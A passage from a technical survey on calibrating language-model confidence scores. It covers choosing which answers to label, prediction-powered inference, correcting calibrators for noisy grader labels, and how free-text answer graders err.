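Labeling more answers selected this way will not shrink the shift, but anyone who knows the chances of selecting a correct answer and a wrong one can undo it. Inverse-probability weights count each selected correct answer five times and each wrong answer once, which restores the ratio of 450 correct answers to 50 wrong ones. With Platt scaling, adding ln 5 to the fitted intercept also removes the shift. Temperature scaling has no intercept to adjust, so the fit must include the offset. T is chosen by fitting σ(z/T − ln 5) to the selected answers, and σ(z/T) then gives the calibrated confidence.

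The intercept correction depends on the curve having the right shape. Platt scaling is a form of logistic regression, which fits most closely where probabilities are near 0.5, and selecting answers by outcome changes which answers those are. In an invented example from Fithian and Hastie, oatmeal raises the risk of a disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. A model with a single oatmeal effect estimates it as 1.4 (in log-odds) from the full population. From equal numbers of sick and healthy people, the estimate is −0.83 even with the intercept corrected, which has the wrong sign. Inverse-probability weights avoid this error because they make the labeled sample represent the whole pool, though they generally make the estimate noisier.

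Ma and colleagues suggest, as future work, including more errors in the calibration set. Without these corrections, that could make calibration worse. If errors were five times as likely as correct answers to enter the set, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K would appear to be about 48% instead of 82%. Most of the model's answer-token scores were close to 1, so a calibrator fitted to this set would assign roughly 0.48 to a typical answer. That is an error of 0.34, twice the ECE of the raw score.

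Selecting answers this way also has a practical problem, because nobody can pick out the incorrect answers before grading them. In the 500-answer bin, the 140 selected answers give the log-odds a standard error of 0.18, compared with 0.28 for 140 random ones. But selecting them requires grading all 500, and using all 500 lowers the standard error to 0.15. Fithian and Hastie's data already had labels, and they wanted to save computation.

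Choosing answers by outcome makes sense when the score costs more than the label. Epidemiologists do this when they take expensive measurements only from patients selected by outcome. A comparable case would be self-consistency scoring, with dozens of samples per question, on mathematics problems that a program can grade for almost nothing. When grades are expensive, the useful version of the proposal is what Ma and colleagues call difficulty-aware sampling, provided that the difficulty estimate comes before the grade.

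### Putting labels where outcomes vary

How many labels each score level should get depends on how the labels will be used. Neyman allocation, the classical method for estimating one overall average, divides the pool into groups (strata) and gives each a number of labels proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. For correctness labels, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's accuracy. Labels go mainly to large groups with accuracy near 50%, because extra labels in a group that is almost always right do little to improve the estimate of the average.

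A calibrator estimates the accuracy at each score level. Ji, Logan and colleagues (2020) show in *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers* that minimizing the average variance of the group estimates, weighted by group size, means allocating labels in proportion to √(w·p(1 − p)), where w is the group's share of the pool and p is its accuracy. Small groups get more labels than under Neyman allocation, which is proportional to w rather than √w. If precision in log-odds matters more, the same calculation gives √(w / (p(1 − p))), which favors groups with accuracy near 0 or 1 instead of those near 1/2.

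The table applies these rules to an invented pool in which 80% of answers have high scores and 98% of those are right, while the other 20% have low scores and half of those are right.

| What the labels should estimate | Labels proportional to | High-score labels | Low-score labels | Expected errors in 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (random sample) | w | 80 | 20 | 12 |
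| Overall accuracy (Neyman) | w√(p(1 − p)) | 53 | 47 | 25 |
| Accuracy at each level | √(w·p(1 − p)) | 36 | 64 | 33 |
| Log-odds at each level | √(w / (p(1 − p))) | 88 | 12 | 8 |

For estimating overall accuracy, 100 labels under Neyman allocation are as good as 228 random ones. The third rule achieves what Ma and colleagues wanted by nearly tripling the number of errors in the sample. It leaves P(correct | score) unchanged because it doesn't select by outcome. The last rule is for someone who needs to know whether confident answers fail 1% or 4% of the time. Even with 88 labels, we would expect fewer than two errors in the high-score group, so a hundred labels are too few to answer that question under any allocation.

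All these gains depend on the score separating easy answers from hard ones. If nearly every score is close to 1, there are no low-score answers to favor.

The rules also require the accuracies that the labels are meant to reveal. Ji and colleagues therefore choose one answer at a time:

1. Give each score bin a prior distribution for its accuracy, centered on the model's own mean confidence there and worth only two labels.
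2. Draw a random accuracy for each bin from its current distribution.
3. Find the bin where one more label would be expected to reduce the weighted variance most, and label a random answer from it.
4. Update that bin's distribution and repeat from step 2.

The resulting mean for each bin is in effect a histogram-binning calibrator, pulled slightly toward the raw confidence. Ji and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets and two text datasets, with ResNet image classifiers and BERT, an early language model used as a text classifier. They measured the error in the estimated ECE as a percentage of the ECE on the full test set. With 100 labels in ten bins, active choice reduced this error from 41% to 22% on ImageNet, from 81% to 37% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and from 126% to 61% on DBpedia. It raised the error from 22% to 23% on CIFAR-100 and from 22% to 29% on 20 Newsgroups.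 These comparisons use the same prior on both sides. The prior alone often helped more than the choice of answers. With 20 random labels on SVHN, for example, the prior cut the error from 384% to 86%.

### Active testing of language models

In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a small model to predict which questions will be hard for a larger one. The small model answers every question ten times. They compute the entropy of its answers, which is zero when all ten agree and rises as the answers vary more, and sort the questions into five strata by entropy. In Neyman's formula, they replace p with the small model's average self-consistency in each stratum. They then label a random sample of the large model's answers from each stratum and average the strata's accuracies, weighted by stratum size.

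This estimate is unbiased even if the small model is a poor guide, because answers are chosen at random within each stratum and the weights are known. Liu and colleagues compared it with uniform random sampling at equal mean squared error.

| Benchmark | Labels with random sampling | Labels with active testing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
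| GPQA-Diamond | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |
| Average | | | 22.9% |

The gains are modest, and better allocation would not increase them much. In one comparison on MMLU-Redux, the method's squared error was 83.7% of random sampling's. Allocating labels by the true spread of outcomes in each stratum, which is unknown in practice, lowered this only to 82.8%. The remaining error arises because the strata still mix right and wrong answers.

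The 22.9% saving applies to estimating a single number, the model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues did not fit a calibrator, and fitting a curve over scores could gain more or less from their scheme. If the labels are reused to fit a calibrator, the strata act like topics, because they depend on the small model's entropy and not on the large model's confidence. Each label therefore needs a weight equal to its stratum's size divided by the number of labels in that stratum. All four benchmarks had answers that a program could extract and check, so the results are little evidence about free-text answers, where grading is most expensive.

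Liu and colleagues also tried giving each question its own selection probability, based on the small model's uncertainty, and weighting the labels to compensate, but this did no better than random sampling. When the small model is confident on a question that the large one gets wrong, that question is unlikely to be selected, and if it is selected, its very large weight dominates the estimate. Sampling by strata limits the weights. Their formula also adds 0.75 to every stratum's standard deviation, which can't exceed 0.5, so no stratum is sampled at more than 1.67 times the rate of another (apart from rounding).

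### Labeling where calibration looks worst

A more direct approach may be to label the answers whose confidence appears most wrong. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu, 2025) describes a method that does this while training a classifier. Each round, the method estimates the calibration error of every unlabeled example from labeled examples with similar predicted probabilities. It selects the examples with the highest estimated error for labeling, breaking ties in favor of the least certain predictions, and then retrains the classifier. It produced lower calibration error and higher accuracy than other ways of choosing examples on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, two versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

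All of these are image datasets, and the study used the labels to train the classifier itself, so we can't tell from it whether the rule would help fit a calibrator to an already trained language model. The same reservation applies to *CALICO* (2024), which also builds calibration into the training of an actively labeled classifier.

For a finished model, the rule would leave P(correct | score) intact because it chooses answers by predicted probability. However, chance in the first few labels could make its estimates misleading. Suppose answers with confidence 0.95 are right only 85% of the time. The first five labeled will all be correct with probability 0.85⁵ = 44%. The estimated gap is then only 5 points, and the rule may use the remaining labels at other confidence levels. Ji and colleagues' rule is less prone to this problem because it selects by uncertainty about a bin's accuracy rather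 than by the estimated gap.

No published experiment seems to have compared a calibrator fitted to a language model's answers using actively chosen labels with one fitted using the same number of random labels. Such an experiment would be easy to run on any benchmark that already has grades, since the experimenter only has to hide them. Until someone runs it, the case for choosing answers by score rests on the variance formulas and on Ji and colleagues' mixed results with classifiers.

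### Using the answers nobody graded

Ungraded answers can also improve an estimate if something can predict their labels. Prediction-powered inference combines a few true labels with many predictions. To estimate the accuracy in a score bin, for instance, a language model could grade every answer and a person could grade a random few:

estimated accuracy = mean prediction on the ungraded answers + mean of (label − prediction) on the graded answers.

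Here, "graded" means graded by the person. The first term is precise but may be biased. The second estimates that bias and removes it, so the sum is unbiased no matter how bad the predictions are, as long as the person's sample is random.

The predictions affect the variance. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, split it into the variance of the predictions divided by the number of ungraded answers, plus the variance of (prediction − label) divided by the number of labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that, for a language model grader, the variance of (prediction − label) equals the rate at which the grader and a person disagree, minus the square of the grader's bias.

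If a bin has 70% accuracy, 50 human-labeled answers and 2,000 unlabeled ones, the labels alone give an accuracy estimate with a standard error of √(0.21/50) = 0.065. Adding grades from a grader that errs equally often in both directions and disagrees with the human labels 10% of the time reduces the standard error to √(0.10/50 + 0.21/2,000) = 0.046, about what 100 human labels alone would give. With 25% disagreement, the combined estimate has a standard error of 0.071, which is worse than using the labels alone. The break-even point is about 20% disagreement.

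A tuning weight λ loosens this limit. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) multiplies every prediction by λ. Any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, and λ = 0 gives the labels-only estimate. With 25% disagreement, λ = 0.4 would make the estimate from the 50 labels about as precise as one from 60 labels alone. But λ usually has to be estimated from the same few labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, estimating λ this way improves on the labels-only estimate only if the correlation between prediction and label exceeds a threshold, which shrinks roughly as 1/√n with the number of labels n. If the correlation is zero, the tuned estimate is always worse than the labels-only estimate.

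This is a serious restriction for calibrators. The confidence score is a reasonable predictor for overall accuracy, but it is almost constant within a narrow score bin, so its correlation with correctness there is close to zero. Estimating P(correct | score) therefore needs a predictor with information beyond the score. Tuning λ separately for each of ten bins is also difficult, because five labels per bin is very little data.

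Fitting one curve to all the labels avoids the second problem. The same correction applies to any average, including the loss that Platt scaling minimizes. The corrected loss is the loss on the ungraded answers with predicted labels, plus the difference between true and predicted loss on the graded ones. Einbinder and colleagues used ungraded data in a similar way to set a threshold that keeps a model's error rate below a target, rather than to fit a calibrator. The threshold varied less between samples when the predicted labels were accurate.

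Calibrating the predictor first can improve it. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) does this with isotonic regression on the labeled answers, and proves that in large samples no other non-decreasing transformation gives a lower variance. Reusing labels this way requires care when samples are small. In simulations with 200 labels, *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a root mean squared error of 0.296 for labels alone, 0.113 with an ideal predictor and 0.309 with a poor one. When the predictor was fitted to the same labels without correcting for the reuse, the error was 0.141, but the nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

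Prediction-powered inference can also be combined with a deliberate choice of which answers to label. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, apply it within strata, which helps when the automatic grader is more reliable on some kinds of answers than on others. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, label cases with higher probability when the predictor is unsure, and weight each label by the inverse of that probability. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) points out that poor uncertainty scores can lead to extreme selection probabilities and so to very noisy estimates, a problem Liu and colleagues also encountered.

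All of this requires knowing each answer's probability of being selected for labeling. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2026) shows that prediction-powered estimates can be biased when the labeled answers come from a different distribution than the rest. If the only graded answers are those that users complained about, most will be errors. Nobody knows what share of errors leads to a complaint, so the graded answers can't be reweighted to represent the pool. A small random sample is more useful for calibration than a large collection of complaints.

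## What wrong grades do to a fitted calibrator

The label counts so far assume every grade is right. Two numbers describe a grader's errors. The false-accept rate, a, is the share of incorrect answers that the grader marks correct. The acceptance rate, b, is the share of correct answers that it marks correct, so the false-reject rate is 1 − b.

### The curve that the fit approaches

The usual model, class-conditional noise, assumes that a and b do not depend on the confidence score once we know whether an answer is correct. A wrong answer with a score of 0.95 is then as likely to be accepted as a wrong answer with a score of 0.30. Let m(z) be the true accuracy at score z (here the score itself, not its logit). Among answers with that score, a share m(z) is correct and passes at rate b, and the rest is incorrect and passes at rate a. Therefore

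P(marked correct | z) = b·m(z) + a·(1 − m(z)) = a + (b − a)·m(z).

A flexible calibrator fitted to the grades approaches this line instead of m(z). For a fairly strict grader with a = 0.05 and b = 0.80, the results are:

| True accuracy at a score | Share marked correct | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.125 | +0.025 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.425 | −0.075 |
| 0.90 | 0.725 | −0.175 |
| 1.00 | 0.800 | −0.200 |

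The error changes sign at a / (a + 1 − b), which is 0.20 here. Above that point the calibrator understates confidence, and no answer can receive a confidence above 0.80. Someone who wanted to skip human review for answers above 0.90 would therefore never skip any. The lenient grader from the first section, with a = 0.20 and b = 1, instead inflates every accuracy below 1.

As in that example, more grades do not remove the error. The line rises as long as b is greater than a, so the answers keep their ranking and AUROC does not reveal the problem.

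Temperature scaling cannot fit the line exactly, but the wrong grades still bias it. If every answer has a score of 0.90 and 90% are correct, the right temperature is 1. These grades mark only 72.5% as correct, so the fitted temperature is ln(0.9/0.1) / ln(0.725/0.275) = 2.27. The fit treats the grader's false rejections as overconfidence by the model.

A majority vote of several graders reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Three graders with these rates and independent errors have a combined a of 0.007 and b of 0.896, so a true accuracy of 0.90 appears as 0.81. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) proves that no fixed vote or average removes the bias at every accuracy unless its average output is 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones.

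Testing a calibrator on answers graded by the same grader doesn't reveal the damage, because a calibrator that perfectly fits the wrong grades has an ECE of zero against them. Hanada and Futami found this pattern in a task of telling animals from vehicles in small photographs, where an image model supplied the score and three people labeled each photograph. Histogram binning fitted to the average of the three labels cut the ECE measured against those labels from 2.8 points to 0.45, but raised the ECE measured against the dataset's original labels.

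The model also assumes that each answer has one true label, which may not hold where people disagree. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) found that temperatures fitted to majority votes left predictions too confident to match the spread of human opinion.

### Correcting the grades

If a and b are known, the line can be inverted. Replace each grade A (1 or 0) with

U = (A − a) / (b − a),

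and fit as usual. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.80, an accepted answer gets 1.267 and a rejected one −0.067. Neither is a possible label, but the averages are right. Correct answers average 0.80 × 1.267 − 0.20 × 0.067 = 1, and incorrect ones average 0.05 × 1.267 − 0.95 × 0.067 = 0. At any score, the corrected labels therefore average m(z).

For histogram binning, the calibrated value is the average of U in the bin, limited to the range 0 to 1. A bin with 72.5% of its answers accepted gets a calibrated value of (0.725 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.90. Isotonic regression can be corrected after fitting in the same way, since shifting and rescaling the labels shifts and rescales the fitted steps equally.

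Temperature and Platt scaling need a corrected log loss. For a calibrated probability p, it is

−U·ln p − (1 − U)·ln(1 − p).

The log loss is linear in the label, so the expected corrected loss equals the expected loss on true labels. However, the impossible labels let the loss fall without limit. For an accepted answer, the second term is 0.267·ln(1 − p), so fitting could keep lowering the loss by pushing p toward 1. Hanada and Futami prevent this by clipping the scores and limiting the parameters. Another solution is to fit the curve a + (b − a)·g(z) to the uncorrected grades, where g is the temperature or Platt curve, and then use g as the calibrator. The ordinary log loss works here because the labels are still 0 and 1.

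ECE can be corrected too. Hanada and Futami's noise-corrected ECE replaces each bin's observed accuracy with the average of U in that bin and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged.

These corrections come with different guarantees:

- Minimizing the corrected log loss gives a log loss on true labels close to the best that the calibrator's family allows. It does not guarantee a lower ECE.
- For histogram binning, Hanada and Futami bound the true ECE of the fitted calibrator. The bound has one term for errors in a and b, and one that shrinks with the square root of the number of grades.
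- Noise-corrected ECE differs from the true ECE by at most the sum of three terms, for bin width, sampling noise and errors in a and b. This requires the gap between accuracy and confidence to change smoothly with the score.

The third guarantee is loose in practice. With ten bins, 10,000 grades and the strict grader's exact a and b, the sampling term alone is 0.06 at 95% confidence. Typical errors are much smaller. In simulations with 8,000 examples and three graders with estimated error rates, the average error was about 0.4 points for two miscalibrated predictors and 1.3 points for a perfectly calibrated one.

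Hanada and Futami tested the calibrators on four tabular datasets, including census income and credit default. They trained six kinds of classifier on the original labels, then simulated two to four graders with different error rates and estimated those rates from the grades. The table shows ECE in points after fitting to the averaged raw grades and then to the corrected ones.

| Dataset | Before fitting | Temperature: raw, corrected | Platt: raw, corrected | Binning: raw, corrected |
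|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.6 | 12.2, 3.0 | 12.3, 2.4 | 9.2, 0.8 |
| CreditDefault | 8.4 | 12.5, 5.5 | 10.1, 2.4 | 9.1, 1.5 |
| HMDA | 6.4 | 15.3, 4.4 | 14.0, 2.0 | 11.4, 0.8 |
| MEPS | 10.7 | 19.1, 12.1 | 11.8, 3.4 | 10.6, 2.4 |

In eleven of the twelve cases, fitting to the raw grades was worse than not calibrating. The correction helped every time, although on MEPS, temperature scaling with the correction still gave a higher ECE than leaving the predictions uncalibrated. The simulated graders followed the noise model exactly, so these results are close to a best case.

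Correction also requires more labels. The variance of a corrected label is P(1 − P) / (b − a)², where P is the share marked correct. At a true accuracy of 0.90, the variance is 0.354 for the strict grader and 0.09 for true labels, so a bin needs about four times as many grades for the same precision. With a = 0.20 and b = 0.70, it needs ten times as many.

Errors in a and b matter more, because extra grades do not reduce them. Suppose b is really 0.80 but the correction uses 0.90. It then estimates a true accuracy of 0.90 as 0.675 / 0.85 = 0.79. If the correction uses 0.70, the estimate is 1.04, which is capped at 1. The estimate of b matters most when most answers are right, and the estimate of a matters most when most are wrong.

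### Estimating the error rates without true labels

One grader's grades are not enough to determine a and b. Hanada and Futami give an example in which scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the share marked correct at score z is 0.35 + 0.3z. A grader with a = 0.2 and b = 0.8 would produce these grades if the true accuracy were 0.25 + 0.5z. A grader with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9 would produce the same grades if the true accuracy were 0.3125 + 0.375z. The true ECE is 0.125 in the first case and 0.156 in the second.

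Two graders are enough if the answers can be split by score into two groups with different accuracies. There are then six unknowns (an a and a b for each grader, and the accuracy of each group) and six observable shares (in each group, the share of answers that the first grader accepts, that the second accepts, and that both accept). Hui and Walter proposed this design in 1980 for evaluating two imperfect medical tests on two populations.

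Here is an invented example:

| Group | First grader accepts | Second grader accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 0.275 | 0.340 | 0.2195 |
| High scores | 0.650 | 0.740 | 0.5770 |

1. Between the groups, the first grader's acceptance share rises by 0.375 and the second's by 0.400. The ratio, 1.067, is the second grader's b − a divided by the first's.
2. If the graders' verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.275 × 0.340 = 0.0935 of the low-score answers. The actual share is higher by 0.126. In the high-score group, the excess is 0.096.
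3. Within a group, this excess comes only from the mixture of correct and incorrect answers. Divided by the ratio from step 1, it equals (q − a)(b − q), where q, a and b all belong to the first grader and q is its acceptance share in the group.
4. The two groups give (0.275 − a)(b − 0.275) = 0.118 and (0.650 − a)(b − 0.650) = 0.090. The solution is a = 0.05 and b = 0.80.
5. The second grader's rates follow from the ratio, a = 0.10 and b = 0.90. The groups' accuracies are 30% and 80%.

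The scores do not have to be calibrated for this, but they must at least partly separate right answers from wrong ones. If the two groups have nearly the same accuracy, step 1 divides one small noisy difference by another. We must also assume that graders accept correct answers more often than incorrect ones, because swapping "correct" and "incorrect" throughout would fit the data equally well.

Score groups are unnecessary with three graders. Their verdicts on an answer can form eight patterns, and the shares of these patterns give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: three values of a, three of b, and the overall accuracy. Hanada and Futami fit this model, which Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979, by maximum likelihood.

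Both designs assume that the graders' errors are independent given whether the answer is correct. This fails when graders share reference answers. Suppose two graders use the same list, which lacks the wording of 15% of the correct answers. Both reject all of those. They accept 94% of the other correct answers and 5% of the incorrect ones, with independent errors, so each grader's true b is 0.80. For groups with accuracies of 30% and 80%, the equations give a = 0.05 and b = 0.95, because they in effect count correct answers missing from the list as incorrect. When the true accuracy is 90%, the corrected estimate is then 75%, hardly better than the uncorrected 72.5%.

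In the extreme case where two graders always agree, the solution is a = 0 and b = 1 however bad they are. This problem cannot be detected from the data, because six equations with six unknowns leave no extra equation to check the solution. A string matcher and a language model given the same reference answer are therefore a poor pair of graders.

Dependence between graders makes only the estimates of a and b unreliable. If these rates are known from another source, Hanada and Futami's correction remains valid even when graders make the same mistakes.

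### Noise-robust temperature scaling

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) applies the same inversion to classifiers whose validation labels are sometimes wrong. In the simplest case, each label is replaced with probability ε by one of the other k − 1 classes, chosen at random. A correct prediction then matches the label with probability b = 1 − ε, and an incorrect one matches it with probability a = ε/(k − 1).

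Noise-robust temperature scaling sorts the predictions into bins of equal size and measures the share of each bin that matches the noisy labels. It then inverts the line relating true accuracy to this share to estimate each bin's true accuracy, and clips the estimate to between 0 and 1. The chosen temperature minimizes the average gap between these estimates and the bins' mean confidence. If some classes are mistaken for each other more often than others, a matrix of error probabilities replaces the single ε.

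Penso tested the method on medical images with 20% of the validation labels replaced. The table gives results for one network type, ResNet-50, as ECE in points over equal-sized bins. The last column comes from applying the formula for the line to the networks' accuracies and is not from Penso.

| Dataset | No calibration | Temperature from true labels | Temperature from noisy labels | Noise-robust temperature | Drop in apparent accuracy |
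|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 11.8 | 1.5 | 12.7 |
| HAM10000 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 18.8 | 3.0 | 17.9 |
| PathMNIST | 11.5 | 2.2 | 13.0 | 2.4 | 16.8 |

Ordinary temperature scaling did worse than no calibration on all three datasets. Its error was about the size the formula predicts, as expected if the temperature lowers confidence to match the apparent accuracy. Penso also found that the fitted temperature rose roughly linearly with the noise level.

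In that experiment the noise level was known. In another, Penso also trained the networks on noisy labels and estimated the error matrix during training. On ChestX-ray14, the correction had an ECE of 12.8 points at 5% noise and 9.7 at 10%, while ordinary temperature scaling had 5.9 and 6.8. The correction did better only at 20% noise, with 7.3 against 12.0. With the true matrix, its ECE stayed below 5 points at every noise level, so the poor results came from errors in the estimated matrix. More than 60% of the images in this dataset belong to one class, and Penso knew of no method for estimating the matrix when classes are unbalanced.

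With many classes, a wrong label rarely matches a wrong prediction, so *a* is tiny (0.014 for the chest X-rays at 20% noise). It can be larger for language models, because a grader of free-text answers can easily accept a wrong one.

### Estimating the error rates from a few human labels

A more direct way to estimate a and b is to have people grade a sample of the answers the automatic grader has already marked. The share of human-approved answers that the grader accepted estimates b, and the share of human-rejected answers that it accepted estimates a. Lee and colleagues use these estimates to correct a model's overall accuracy with the formula (share accepted − a) / (b − a), known in epidemiology as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The same estimates can be used to correct a whole calibration curve.

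Suppose people grade 200 answers and find half of them correct, and the automatic grader is again the strict one. The standard errors are 0.022 for a and 0.040 for b. Even with unlimited automatic grades, the corrected confidence would have the standard errors in the first row below. The other rows show the standard errors from the 200 human labels alone, for ten equal bins and for a two-parameter curve, which by a rough rule needs a fifth as many labels.

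| Calibrator | Standard error at true accuracy 0.90 | At true accuracy 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic grades, corrected with 200 human labels | 0.048 | 0.030 |
| Histogram binning on the 200 human labels | 0.067 | 0.112 |
| Platt scaling on the 200 human labels | 0.030 | 0.050 |

The correction beats histogram binning because all the bins share the same two error rates. It has no clear advantage over Platt scaling, which needs no assumption about the grader if the sigmoid has the right shape. Correcting automatic grades is therefore mainly useful when a sigmoid fits the calibration curve badly.

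For overall accuracy, Lee and colleagues work out when the correction has a lower variance than the human labels alone. A grader that is equally reliable on correct and incorrect answers has to be right more than 85% of the time to meet this condition. At 85%, the correction only matches the variance of the human labels for a model with 50% accuracy. The strict grader would meet the condition for a model with 50% accuracy, but for one with 90% accuracy, the corrected estimate would have almost three times the variance of the human labels alone. None of seven language model graders met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

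Prediction-powered inference, described in the previous section, can use the same human labels without estimating a and b. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that this method has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. But it can be biased when the human labels come from a different pool of answers. Lee and colleagues simulated a test set with 50% accuracy and human-labeled sets with accuracies from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased because it only requires the grader's error rates to stay the same. Error rates measured on old questions can therefore be used for new ones, provided the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on both.

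That condition can fail when the answers come from a different model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the accuracy of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. With Mistral Large as the grader, b − a was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but it came out 12.7 points behind on the raw grades and 33 points behind after a correction that used one shared pair of error rates. Estimating separate rates for each model gave an interval for the difference from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful. The interval is so wide because the correction divides by b − a, which magnifies any error more than tenfold when b − a is 0.09.

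For a calibrator, it follows that people should grade answers from the model being calibrated, and that a small b − a is a reason to discard the grader instead of correcting it. Choosing which answers people grade by confidence score is harmless under the noise model, because the error rates do not depend on the score. Choosing them by the automatic verdict can bias the estimates of a and b. If people check only accepted answers, for example, every correct answer in the sample is an accepted one, so b appears to be 1.

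Human labels can also test the noise model. If the grader accepts wrong answers more often when their scores are high, a single value of a is too low for high scores and too high for low ones. Suppose the real a is 0.25 at some high score where half the answers are correct. The grader then accepts 52.5% of them, and a correction with a = 0.05 gives 0.63 instead of 0.50. Comparing the grader's false-accept rate above and below the median score would reveal a difference this large, but only with enough incorrect answers on both sides.

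### Calibrating on coin tosses

Srey and colleagues tested their calibrator, the small neural network described earlier, with 10% to 50% of the labels for Ministral-3-8B's answers corrupted. They averaged the results over ten confidence scores. With half the labels corrupted, ECE on TriviaQA still fell by 22.8 points, more than the 17.5 points with clean labels. On PopQA, the improvement shrank from 21.6 points to 5.6. They conclude that calibration still improves when labels are noisy.

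The noise model suggests a different explanation. If corrupting a label means flipping it, corrupting a random half of the labels makes a and b both 0.5. Every label is then a coin toss, and the best fit is a constant 0.5 at every score. The ECE of that constant is the distance between the model's accuracy and 50%, so it depends on the dataset and not on anything the calibrator has learned.

The published averages allow a rough test. If the output was close to 0.5 everywhere, the ECE after fitting implies the model's accuracy. The raw scores separately give an upper limit on accuracy, because a score that is overconfident throughout cannot have an ECE above the model's error rate. The last row applies this limit using the raw score with the highest ECE on each dataset.

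| | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ECE of the raw scores | 27.1 | 33.1 | 35.3 |
| Mean ECE after fitting to clean labels | 9.6 | 6.5 | 13.8 |
| Mean ECE with half the labels corrupted | 4.3 | 10.9 | 29.7 |
| Accuracy implied by a constant 0.5 | 46% | 39% | 20% |
| Highest accuracy the raw scores allow | 52% | 42% | 25% |

The implied accuracies are all within the limits. A constant 0.5 would also have the same ECEs at accuracies of 54%, 61% and 80%, respectively, but the limits exclude those values. The AUROC results support the same conclusion. On SciQ, corrupting half the labels lowered the average AUROC by 14.7 points, from 64.4 to 49.7, which is about what an uninformative score would get. Replacing half the labels with random ones, instead of flipping them, would have left a = 0.25 and b = 0.75 and preserved much of the ranking.

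A near-constant output explains both results. Error was low on TriviaQA because the model was right about half the time, and high on PopQA because it was right about a fifth of the time. On TriviaQA, the constant even had a lower error than the network fitted to clean labels, which had an error of 9.6 points. This explanation is an inference from averages, not a finding by Srey and colleagues. The fitted outputs or the model's accuracy on each dataset would settle whether it is correct.

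The results at lower noise levels fit the model less closely. If accuracy is below 50% at every score, flipping a share r of the labels should add an error of r × (1 − 2 × accuracy). For PopQA, where accuracy is 20%, that is 6 points for every 10% of labels flipped. The measured ECE was 13.8 points with clean labels and 11.1, 19.7, 22.7, 28.3 and 29.7 as corruption rose from 10% to 50%. After the first step, it rises at about the predicted rate, on top of the error the network already had with clean labels. On SciQ, the average AUROC was still 3.9 points above that of the raw scores with 30% of the labels corrupted, compared with 5.5 points with clean labels. This would be expected if this kind of noise compresses the probabilities but keeps their order.

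## How graders of free-text answers err

The corrections for wrong grades assume that a grader's error rates on correct and incorrect answers each stay the same across confidence scores. This assumption often fails for free-text answers, because an answer's length or wording can both mislead the grader and change the confidence score, making grading errors more common at some scores than at others.

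### From exact match to language model graders

Most graders compare an answer with the dataset's list of reference answers. The simplest, **exact match**, accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference apart from details such as case and punctuation. In an example from Kapoor and colleagues, it rejects "Daoism" when the reference is "Taoism".

**Token-overlap** graders score an answer by the words it shares with the reference. The usual measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer). The grader accepts answers whose F1 is above a threshold. If the reference is "Glasgow", the answer "The first UK city chosen was Glasgow" has six words besides the article, so its precision is 1/6, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.29. A grader with a threshold of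 0.3 or 0.5, both common in published studies, would reject this correct answer. The same grader would accept "New Zealand national rugby team" when the reference is "New Zealand national cricket team", because the F1 is 0.8.

**Containment** accepts any answer that includes a reference answer, so it passes full sentences but also answers that list several candidates, one of them right. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a question about moving quickly on foot, where the wrong answer "A bank run" passes because it contains the reference "run".

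**Learned equivalence models** are small models trained to predict whether two answers mean the same thing. BEM builds on the language model BERT, and PEDANTS is a classifier that follows the rules of quiz competitions. Both handle reworded answers better than string matching does, but they mark many wrong answers as correct.

**Language model graders** read the question, the references and the answer, and return a verdict or a score. They can recognize paraphrases and can tell that a bank run is not a way of moving. If they see only the references, however, they inherit any gaps in them. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, give three correct answers that both exact match and a language model grader rejected:

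| Question | Answer | Reference | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the largest city in Ohio? | Columbus | Cleveland | The reference is out of date |
| Where in Australia does Dame Edna Everage come from? | Melbourne | Moonee Ponds | The reference names a suburb of the city |
| Which team has the nickname "Black Caps"? | New Zealand Cricket | New Zealand national cricket team | The grader read the answer too literally |

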